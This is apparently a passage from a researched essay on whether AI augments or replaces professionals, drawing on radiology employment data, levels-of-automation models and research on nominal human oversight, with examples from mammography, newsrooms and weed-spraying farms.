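# Whether AI augments or replaces professionals: evidence from medical diagnosis, journalism and farming

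## What it means for AI to augment or replace a professional

Artificial intelligence (AI) augments a professional when it does part of the work or gives advice, and a person still makes the decision and can change the result. It automates work when it performs a task or makes a decision that a person used to handle. It replaces jobs when fewer people work in an occupation because AI does their tasks. Discussions of AI in medicine, journalism and farming use all three ideas, and people often switch between them without noticing.

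Researchers disagree on where augmentation ends. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reserve "automation" for tasks that AI performs end to end with little or no human involvement, and "augmentation" for cases where people keep the main responsibility and decision-making authority. They also note that some scholars doubt a clear line is possible. A lot of real work falls in between, such as a report that software writes in full and a doctor signs. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a classification of work with generative AI, draws the line solely by who makes the decision. Of its twenty types of work, ten have a human decision-maker and ten have an AI decision-maker, with varying amounts of help from the other.

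Three separate questions remain: which tasks the AI performs, who makes the final decision, and how many people stay employed. Answering one says little about the others. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance, two of which illustrate this. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified worker through an inspection. The "Assistant" takes a trained technician's photographs, data and notes, and recommends which tests to run. Both tools leave a person employed to do the physical work, so a headcount would not show that the technician weighs recommendations while the uncertified worker follows directions.

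Patent evidence has the same limitation. Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* that most of the 24,758 AI patents they studied suit tasks where a machine would replace a person rather than work with one. In healthcare, automated image analysis appears far more often than help with planning a patient's therapy. The patents give some indication of which tasks inventors want machines to perform, but a hospital that buys the image analysis may still have a doctor read every scan, and may end up hiring more doctors.

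### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually start by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff, documents findings and keeps up with research. If AI takes over one task, the others remain. In the model developed by Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others, automation has two opposing effects. Workers lose the income they earned from the automated task. But the work as a whole becomes cheaper, so customers may want more of it, which raises demand for the tasks people still do.

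When AI speeds up part of a professional's work, it can reduce or increase the number of professionals needed. In a made-up example, a radiology department sees 400 patients a week, and each patient takes 30 minutes of image reading and 30 minutes of other work. That adds up to 400 hours, or ten radiologists working 40 hours each. If AI cuts the reading to 15 minutes, the same 400 patients take 300 hours, or seven and a half radiologists. But if quicker and cheaper scans bring in 600 patients, the department needs 450 hours, or a little over eleven radiologists. It would need the original ten at about 533 patients, a third more than before.

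If AI did all of the reading in this example, each patient would take 30 minutes of a radiologist's time, so 800 patients would keep all ten radiologists busy. If that many came, nobody would lose a job, even though the department's radiologists would no longer read images.

Pay depends on which tasks are automated, as well as how many. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour. Autor and Thompson argue that software took over the simple parts of accounting work and left the problem-solving, so fewer people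 qualified and those who did earned more. For stock clerks, software took over the tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left the counting and shelving.

Two occupations would be weak evidence, but the same pattern holds across the 303 occupations in the study. Autor and Thompson concede that the accounting figures might instead mean that clerks became so productive that employers ran out of work for them. Either way, a tool can leave every decision with professionals and still lower their pay, for instance by letting less experienced people do the same work.

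All this assumes that a job's tasks stay together. In the clerk model, each worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) finds that AI can remove a task and leave a narrower job when the tasks are loosely connected, but that the job tends to stay whole when they depend on each other. Transcribing an interview is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a reporter's job, but deciding which of the speaker's remarks is news is harder to separate because it draws on everything else the reporter knows about the story.

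### From advice to full autonomy

Counting tasks does not show who makes the decision. The most widely used tools for that come from engineering psychology. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine might take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A machine can do nearly all of one function and hardly any of another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out a user's decision entirely by itself but only suggests an insight during analysis.

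The functions are accompanied by a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Above that, the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards, or only on request. At level 10 it decides and acts without any human involvement.

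*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind rather than degree. Level 5 requires a person's approval before anything happens, whereas level 6 gives the person a veto window and proceeds unless they intervene. If that person is busy or asleep, the process is delayed at level 5, but at level 6 it continues and any mistake goes through.

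For most purposes, the ten levels reduce to three arrangements. Up to level 5, a person decides with advice. At level 6, the AI's choice stands unless a person objects. From level 7 upwards, the AI decides alone, within limits people have set. This grouping loses detail, in particular because it rates a whole task once instead of rating each of the four functions separately. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of software developers, also rates each task once, losing the same detail so that very different tasks can be compared. It uses a five-level scale ordered by who decides and who acts.

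There are two reasons to be careful with any such ladder. First, it implies that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a good design can have plenty of both; a surgical robot automates a great deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. (Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.) Second, even the lower levels, where AI only advises, may interfere with a professional's judgement. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, complain that medical "decision support" tools, which still count as advice, mostly give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own.

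### The right to decide and the ability to decide

Formal authority is the right, under law, contract or company rules, to make or sign the final decision. Effective control is the ability to notice a wrong AI output and change the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drew this distinction for companies, where directors with the right to reject any proposal may still approve nearly every one because the managers below them know much more.

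Their model is simple enough to write down. A superior manages to inform herself about a decision with probability *E*, and then picks the option she prefers, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on a subordinate, who has a proposal ready with probability *e*. She approves it unexamined, and on average it is worth a fraction *α* of *B*. Informing herself costs her *g*(*E*). Her expected payoff is therefore

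*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*).

In a hypothetical newsroom, an editor is the superior and drafting software is the subordinate. The software always has a draft ready (*e* = 1), its drafts are worth 95 per cent of what the editor would have produced (*α* = 0.95), and she has time to look properly into one story in five (*E* = 0.2). She signs every story, but her own judgement settles only a fifth of them. Ignoring the time she spends checking, she gets 96 per cent of the best possible result, and checking three stories in five would only raise that to 98 per cent. Approving drafts unread can therefore be sensible, at least on average, and need not be a sign of laziness.

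The analogy is imperfect in places. Aghion and Tirole were writing about subordinates with their own interests, whereas here *α* is the software's accuracy. The editor may also have no good estimate of *α*, and average accuracy can be high even if one story in a thousand is libellous.

Nominal oversight means that a person has formal authority over an AI's output but lacks effective control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and lists what a reviewer may be missing: time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and reject or change the recommendation before it takes effect. Even a reviewer who meets these conditions can fail through automation bias (accepting a machine's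 output when other evidence shows it is wrong) or deskilling (losing one's unaided ability through reliance on a tool).

People can also exercise control before any particular case comes up. A case-level decision concerns one patient, article, field or plant, while a rule-level decision concerns the settings, thresholds or limits within which AI handles many cases. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. A person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, though nobody can step in during the half-second that matters. Baum and Laux add that the person must be able to see how the system behaves in use and revise the setting, because a setting that can never change is just part of the design.

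### One mammogram, one article, one field

The table applies these terms to a screening mammogram, a short article on a company's quarterly results, and a field where a sprayer with cameras kills weeds among the crop. The details are illustrative.

| | Mammogram | News article | Sprayed field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | X-ray images, patient's history | Company's published accounts | Camera images of the ground |
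| Analysing it | Mark suspicious areas | Pick out and compare the figures | Tell weeds from crop |
| Choosing | Call the woman back for tests, or not | Publish, change or hold | Spray this plant, or not |
| Acting | Send the letter | Post the article | Open the nozzle |
| Case-level decision | This woman's recall | This article | This plant, or this field today |
| Rule-level decision | The score at which software flags a scan | Which kinds of story may run without an editor | How sure the software must be before it sprays |
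| Formal authority | Radiologist | Editor | Farmer |

Baum and Laux describe the advice arrangement for mammograms, in which software flags likely abnormalities and the radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides about follow-up tests. Alternatively, the software might clear a scan as normal unless a radiologist reverses the decision within a day, or clear every scan below a certain score without anyone looking. The radiologist's effective control varies even under the advice arrangement. A radiologist who reads the image first can compare an independent opinion with the software's, while one who sees the software's marks first is partly influenced by them and may only glance at the unmarked areas, where any cancer the software missed would be.

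Suppose the software drafting the article misreads a loss as a profit. An editor who has only the draft can tidy the prose but will almost certainly miss the error. With the company's accounts and ten minutes to check them, she can catch it, though her formal authority is the same in both cases. The newsroom could also publish the draft after fifteen minutes unless an editor objects, or let the software publish without an editor whenever its figures match the accounts. The second rule might well catch more wrong numbers than a hurried editor would, but it would not catch a story that is accurate and misses the point.

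In farming, speed limits how much a person can approve. A farmer could work from advice, using a map that shows where the weeds are, or could let tomorrow's spraying go ahead unless he cancels it. But once the sprayer is moving and choosing plant by plant, nobody can approve each choice. The farmer still makes the case-level decision about whether to spray the field today and the rule-level decision about how sensitive the sprayer should be. Requiring too much certainty lets weeds survive, while requiring too little wastes herbicide on bare soil and crop. He will see much of this when he walks the rows a week later, and he can change the setting before the next pass. He has handed over thousands of small decisions, but he arguably has more control over the result than the editor with no accounts in front of her.

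The three occupations also differ in who answers for a mistake. Clinicians hold a licence, owe a duty to their patients, and can be sued or lose the licence over an error, so a hospital cannot hand their decisions to software as easily as it might hand over scheduling. Reporters mostly lack the final say. Their editors answer for what the organisation publishes, so AI may take work from the reporter while the decision it affects is the editor's. Farmers usually own the business. They may need a certificate to handle pesticides, but generally no superior approves their choices, and when a machine sprays badly, the loss comes out of their own harvest.

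## Three views of what AI does to professional work

People who agree on the definitions still disagree about how AI will change professional work. Some expect professionals to keep making the decisions, and to make better ones with AI's help. Others expect AI to take over the decisions and, in time, many of the jobs. A third group expects professionals to keep signing decisions that software has in effect made. Radiology, the reading of X-rays and other medical scans, has become the test case for all three views.

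### The case for augmentation

David Autor, the labour economist who co-wrote the study of accounting and stock clerks, gives the most hopeful account. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) starts from the premise that a skill pays well only if people need it and few have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both keep vehicles from hitting people, but in 2022 American controllers earned a median of $132,250 and crossing guards $33,380, because it takes years to train a controller.

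Older computers could only follow explicit rules. They took over much of the clerical work of finding and organising information, which left doctors, lawyers and managers more time for judgement and made that judgement more valuable. AI learns from examples, so it can help with judgement too. Autor hopes that people with solid but less elite training will use it to make decisions that a small group of experts now reserves for itself.

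Autor's model is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with an extra master's degree who can interpret tests, diagnose and prescribe. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. AI did not cause this growth. Nurses and doctors invented the role in the 1960s, set up the training and certification, and fought the American Medical Association over what nurses could legally do. Electronic records later made the job easier. Autor thinks AI could widen the range of decisions such people can safely make.

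This sort of augmentation may look a lot like replacement to the doctor, because the nurse practitioner now makes a decision that used to be the doctor's. Autor counts the weakening of doctors' monopoly as one of the benefits.

Autor points to experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. In one, professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 per cent less time, and the weakest writers with it did about as well as the median writer without it. In another, new customer service agents with AI suggestions reached a level in three months that normally took ten. He also reports an exception, an experiment in which AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses even though it was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. He blames a lack of training in how to use it.

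Autor argues that tools destroy some kinds of expertise and create others, and he sees no law that the destruction must outweigh the creation. He is answering the objection that all this describes a passing phase, because software that can now supply some of a doctor's judgement may eventually supply the rest. He gives two examples. London cab drivers spent years memorising streets, and navigation apps made that knowledge nearly worthless. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, could do little more than watch the sky until radar and radio arrived.

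Autor also doubts that advice can replace training. An amateur who follows an online video on replacing a fuse box will be in trouble as soon as the wiring differs from what the video shows, whereas an electrician can use the same video well. This argument is persuasive as long as AI can't deal with the unexpected wiring either. Autor concedes that automation has lately outpaced the creation of new work, and he presents his argument as a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

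Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, agrees in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that augmentation is possible but worries that too few people have a reason to pursue it. He is mainly concerned with bargaining power. Workers whose skills a company still needs can insist on a share of its earnings and a say in how it runs. Workers whom a machine can imitate lose both, and even if a government supports them generously, they have no leverage to stop a later government from cutting that support.

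He finds reasons to imitate human work almost everywhere. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks can be done. Managers like to give an existing task to a machine because they can measure the savings without reorganising the work around it. Governments encourage this by taxing wages more heavily than equipment. Constantinides and Quercia support this part of the argument in their patent study, where they trace the large number of patents for replacing people partly to the short-term rewards for cutting labour costs.

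Brynjolfsson uses a thought experiment about ancient Greece to argue that employers aren't necessarily right to choose automation because it is cheaper and easier. Suppose the inventor Daedalus had automated every job of that time, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value in today's economy comes from goods and services that nobody in ancient Greece had, so a society that only automates existing tasks misses most of the gains. This is a good argument about whole economies over long periods, but it is much less persuasive for a hospital with a deficit this year.

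Brynjolfsson also applies the bundle-of-tasks argument to radiology. He points out that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that a US government database lists 26 other tasks in the job. He and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates the current generation of AI, so I would be wary of assuming it still holds.

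 The same database entry would look different if software could draft the report and answer the patient's questions too.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't, as he had been saying for nearly a decade. His reason is that people and machines make different mistakes. Even if software found 95 per cent of the nodules in lung scans and radiologists found 90 per cent, he says, the radiologists would not be redundant, because they would find some of the nodules that the software missed.

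The number of nodules a radiologist and the software find together depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose the software misses 50 of 1,000 nodules and the radiologist finds 90% when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, she finds 45 of those 50, and together they find 995. If the software misses only nodules that are too faint for anyone to see, she finds none of them and the total stays at 950. The real total is presumably somewhere in between. This calculation also assumes that she searches as hard after seeing the software's answer as she would without it, and it leaves out false alarms.

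### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down.

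The ten years have now passed. The table draws on Quiroz-Gutierrez and two other accounts. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (2026) reports a Yale School of Medicine study, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) summarises work by its own research institute.

| United States | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | AuntMinnie |
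| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | AuntMinnie |
| Residency (specialist training) positions | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | AuntMinnie |
| Share of radiologists leaving each year | 1.1% (2014) | 2.5% (2022) | ACR |
| Average pay | | $571,000 (2025), up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Open job postings | | 7,469 (May 2026) | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The counts differ somewhat, but all of them show an increase in radiologists. ACR's institute found 17.3 per cent more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014, while an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez put the growth over the last decade at about 10 per cent. The job postings amount to roughly one for every five radiologists in practice in 2022, though some jobs may appear twice, and 1,470 of the postings had been open for more than 60 days.

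Radiologists also have more scans to read. The ACR reports that imaging volumes have grown faster than the number of radiologists, and its institute expects the shortage to last. If radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic, their number will grow by 20.9 per cent by 2055, while MRI scans will grow by 17 per cent and CT scans by 25 per cent. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN report republished by GRASP Lab, cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

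Hinton's forecast was therefore badly wrong about jobs. Following his advice would have made the shortage worse, because residents who started in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He was more accurate on that narrower point, and Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that analyzes images as well as doctors or better.

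Radiologists may have stayed busy because of complementarity, which means that AI makes each radiologist more productive and so more worth hiring. Another possible explanation is that hospitals have barely begun to let AI do the work, while an ageing population needs more scans every year. Both explanations fit the figures in the table, but they imply very different things about the next ten years.

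The history of radiology offers some support for complementarity. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year. Nobody laid them off, and because results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent. This shows that demand can rise when results arrive sooner, but radiologists were still interpreting the images, so it does not show what happens when software reads them.

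Mousa also cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. By the same arithmetic as in the made-up department with 400 patients, they would need 22 per cent more scans to stay fully occupied if AI halved their interpreting time, and 56 per cent more if it did all the interpreting. A radiologist who works from home and spends 90 per cent of the day reading scans would need 82 per cent more if AI halved the reading time.

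Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* reports a projection that imaging will grow by 16.9 to 26.9 per cent by 2055 if each person has as many scans as now, and that the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7 per cent. Population growth and ageing alone would therefore not keep all radiologists busy if AI halved the reading time. Faster or cheaper scans would also have to create much new demand, as digital images did.

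The evidence for slow adoption is more direct. Mousa reports a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 per cent of those trying or using it reported a high degree of success. Some of the problems were technical. A tool's accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, and most tools could detect only one finding in one type of image.

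Law and money accounted for much of the rest. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires far more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed; one policy is titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital could therefore still need all its radiologists to sign off on scans, even if its software outperformed them.

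At least one large employer says regulation is holding it back from replacing professionals with AI. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI". He is prepared to start in some circumstances once regulation allows it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists*. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and has not been able to try it either, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, as AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports.

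Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a general explanation for delays like this one. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), held that adoption in high-stakes fields trails invention by decades.

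Kapoor and colleagues think some delays do harm, and they give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Since clinical trials slow down new medicines, they want people to ask whether trials could be faster. Applying their argument to radiology would mean asking which of the payment and insurance rules protect patients and which mainly protect radiologists.

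The record looks more like slow adoption with growing demand than proof that AI complements radiologists. Most of the growth in the Yale figures occurred in years when few hospitals had useful AI, and hardly any radiologists have yet worked with a system legally allowed to replace them. The record does refute the idea that employers will drop a profession as soon as software performs well on its central task.

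Headcounts may also miss the first effects. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a 2026 commentary by Jones and Patrick O'Donnell, warns that AI may be absorbing the routine work that beginners used to learn from. Pay could also change before employment does. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg points out that most breast radiologists are now paid by the amount of work they do, so software that reads scans on its own could cut their income sharply.

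### The case for replacement

Richard Susskind, who writes on technology and the law, and his son Daniel, an economist, set out the fullest version of this view in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They argue that professions exist because no one can know enough medicine, law and accounting to get through life. Society therefore made what they call a grand bargain, giving doctors and lawyers exclusive rights over certain work in return for a promise to be competent and honest. The Susskinds think the bargain now serves the public poorly, because most people can't afford the best advice and professionals have little reason to change that.

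The Susskinds treat professional work as a set of tasks, whereas professionals tend to describe it as a single craft that requires judgement throughout. For each task, the Susskinds ask who or what could do it to an acceptable standard at the lowest cost. Some tasks go to less qualified staff, some to the client and a growing number to machines. They expect technology to augment professionals for a while, making them more efficient, and then to displace most of them. Ten years in which radiologists do well would therefore be only weak evidence against their theory.

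They also argue that a machine can do a doctor's work without thinking like a doctor. A system that compares a scan with millions of others does not need a radiologist's intuition if it reaches the right answer. In their view, patients see doctors because they want to be healthy and this has been the way to achieve it.

Defenders of augmentation reply that the tasks can't be separated so neatly. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the surgeon reads the scan differently. The Susskinds can accept this and answer that whatever work is left over also consists of tasks, and that organisations can rearrange work once it is profitable. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) is blunter, writing in *AI is not a normal technology* that they have yet to hear why AI could not learn any given thing that people do, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train AI on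 the recordings. The post treats the whole debate as one about capability and leaves out the insurance policy and the payment rule.

A more technical argument concerns the reviewer. Suppose AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases. A professional then checks every case, corrects a fraction *c* of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes a fraction *s* of its correct answers. Together they are right in

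*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of all cases, and the review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a*·*s*.

In a hypothetical example, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches half of them corrects 25 answers, so her review does harm if she also spoils more than 25 of the 950 that were right. If the AI improves to 99 per cent and she still catches half its mistakes, she corrects only 5 answers, and her review does harm if she spoils more than 5 of the 990 that were right. As the AI improves, the reviewer has to become extremely reluctant to overrule it, and the hospital pays her the same salary for a shrinking gain.

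The argument is correct, but people often overstate it. The formula leaves out how accurate the reviewer would be alone. Someone who would get only 85 per cent right unaided could still improve the result by correcting only the software's obvious mistakes. One of Mousa's interviewees, for example, had seen a model mistake surgical staples for a haemorrhage. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

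Chess is the usual precedent. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, until the programs improved so much that the player mostly hindered them. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) uses the same comparison to discuss where human input still improves on AI's output. However, a chess program has complete information about the position, while a radiology program may lack relevant facts, such as that the patient had surgery last week.

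Checking AI output can also use up the time that AI was meant to save. An article summarised by MedicalBrief predicts that radiologists will keep checking every AI result because they fear being liable for errors. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares such tools to backseat drivers and says that anyone who wants to help should take the wheel. He adds that only an extremely accurate system would allow a radiologist to step away.

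The other main support for this view is how quickly AI is improving. In 2025 Mousa wrote that every question about a scan needed a separate model. By September 2026 the FDA had cleared a single product that finds and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). In June it gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a product's review, to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai, a competitor, announced at the end of November that its own drafting software had received the same status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough status is not approval, and both products leave the final report to a doctor. Still, the technical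 half of the explanation for slow adoption is becoming less convincing.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out research projects from start to finish, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, the professions will lose tasks unevenly. For example, a biopsy can confirm whether a scan contains a nodule, but doctors may never be able to confirm whether they should operate on a frail patient of 85.

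Insurers also object that faulty software could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, many more than one careless radiologist would. Supporters of replacement can answer that people already make many errors in diagnostic imaging. Knowable Magazine puts the rate at 3 to 5 per cent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. This is a fair point about average error rates, but it does not address the insurers' worry that software repeats the same error everywhere at once.

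### The case that oversight becomes nominal

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator slow and unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate, which generally means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

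People are bad at both monitoring a machine and taking over from it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again by the time they have to step in. The machine is also most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge finds it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

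If a computer makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person cannot check that decision properly, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The person can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable.

She also noticed that early automated plants ran well partly because their operators had learnt to do the work by hand, which their successors would not have done. Radiology may soon be in the same position. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to see when the machine is wrong. Today's senior radiologists learnt on scans that no software had marked, but a trainee who starts this year may never read many unmarked scans.

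Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) shifts the focus from the people who use algorithms to the people who write the rules for using them. Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example in deciding on benefits or bail. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's recommendations, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". After reviewing the research, Green concluded that people mostly can't spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although all the policies assume they can.

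More troublingly, Green concludes that such a policy can be worse than none. A government can reassure critics of a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, which makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safer. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency switched the system on.

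In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, often takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. The operators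 and pilots made real mistakes, but Elish argues that designers and managers had set them up to make those mistakes and then had someone convenient to blame.

A doctor who signs AI drafts could end up in the same position. The insurance clauses that Mousa describes cover only results that a licensed physician has reviewed, so her signature keeps the insurance valid whether or not she had time to check the draft. Hospitals may therefore keep a reviewer even after she stops improving the results, both to stay insured and to have someone to blame for errors.

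Professionals can reasonably reply that a radiologist opens every scan, unlike an operator who sits in a control room waiting for an alarm. She also has a licence to lose, and if Jha is right, the danger is that she checks too much. Langlotz notes that doctors override automatic drug warnings about half the time, which suggests that they do not obey computers blindly.

But the drug warnings are a weak comparison. They follow simple rules that a doctor can test against what she knows, and many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient. A neural network usually gives no reasons, and it is nearly always right. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to such systems, and more so as they improve. Doctors who have a motive to check also need the time to do it. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may well check her first fifty scans of the day more carefully than her last fifty.

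Supporters of replacement draw the opposite lesson from the same evidence. They argue that if the reviewer adds nothing, institutions should save the money and let the software decide. Green and Elish give grounds for caution, because removing an ineffective check does not show that the software was safe without it. But their work also undercuts the common compromise in which an institution adopts AI, keeps a person "in the loop" and assumes that this is enough.

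### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about *c*, the share of the AI's mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and *s*, the share of its right answers that she spoils. Langlotz believes that radiologists can correct enough mistakes to be worth having. The replacement view is right only if they can't, or soon won't. Researchers can measure both quantities, and there is no reason to expect the same values for a mammogram, a news story and a diseased apple tree. An overall verdict on whether "humans plus AI" beat AI alone would therefore be of little use.

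They also disagree about who decides in practice. Suppose a radiologist signs 200 AI-drafted reports a day and changes three. Autor might see an expert who can now do more, while the Susskinds might see a profession that is disappearing. Bainbridge would probably ask how she chose the three. The hospital's staffing figures would be the same under all three interpretations, which is why a decade of data on radiologists' jobs has settled so little about their decisions. The hospital would also need to know what she looked at and what would have happened to those 200 patients without her.

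A good result in the first week is little evidence that reviewers will keep checking over months and years. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a radiology technology company, told Knowable Magazine that she would watch for a decline by comparing how often a radiologist accepts a tool's results with how often the tool is right. If the tool is right 95 per cent of the time and the radiologist accepts 99 per cent of its results, the radiologist is accepting at least four wrong results in every hundred, and someone should talk to them. A radiologist who rejects many more results than the tool gets wrong is rejecting correct ones.

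Kottler's suggestion assumes that an institution can fix weak oversight once it finds it. Autor is similarly hopeful and would start with training. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of doctors said they had received no training on AI. Bainbridge's argument implies that training must make up for more as the machine improves, because the reviewer gets less practice. Green would not let a government agency rely on a reviewer until it had evidence that the review works. If AI becomes so accurate that even a rested, well-trained specialist with plenty of time seldom improves on it, checking its answers one by one will achieve very little. Real oversight may still be possible, but people will have to exercise it over the rules the system follows.

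## Whether a clinician's review improves an AI diagnosis

The usual argument for keeping a doctor in charge of AI diagnosis is that the two together do better than either alone. Recent trials give fairly good evidence that doctors with AI do better than doctors without it. There is little evidence that they do better than AI alone, which is the comparison that shows whether the doctor's review adds anything.

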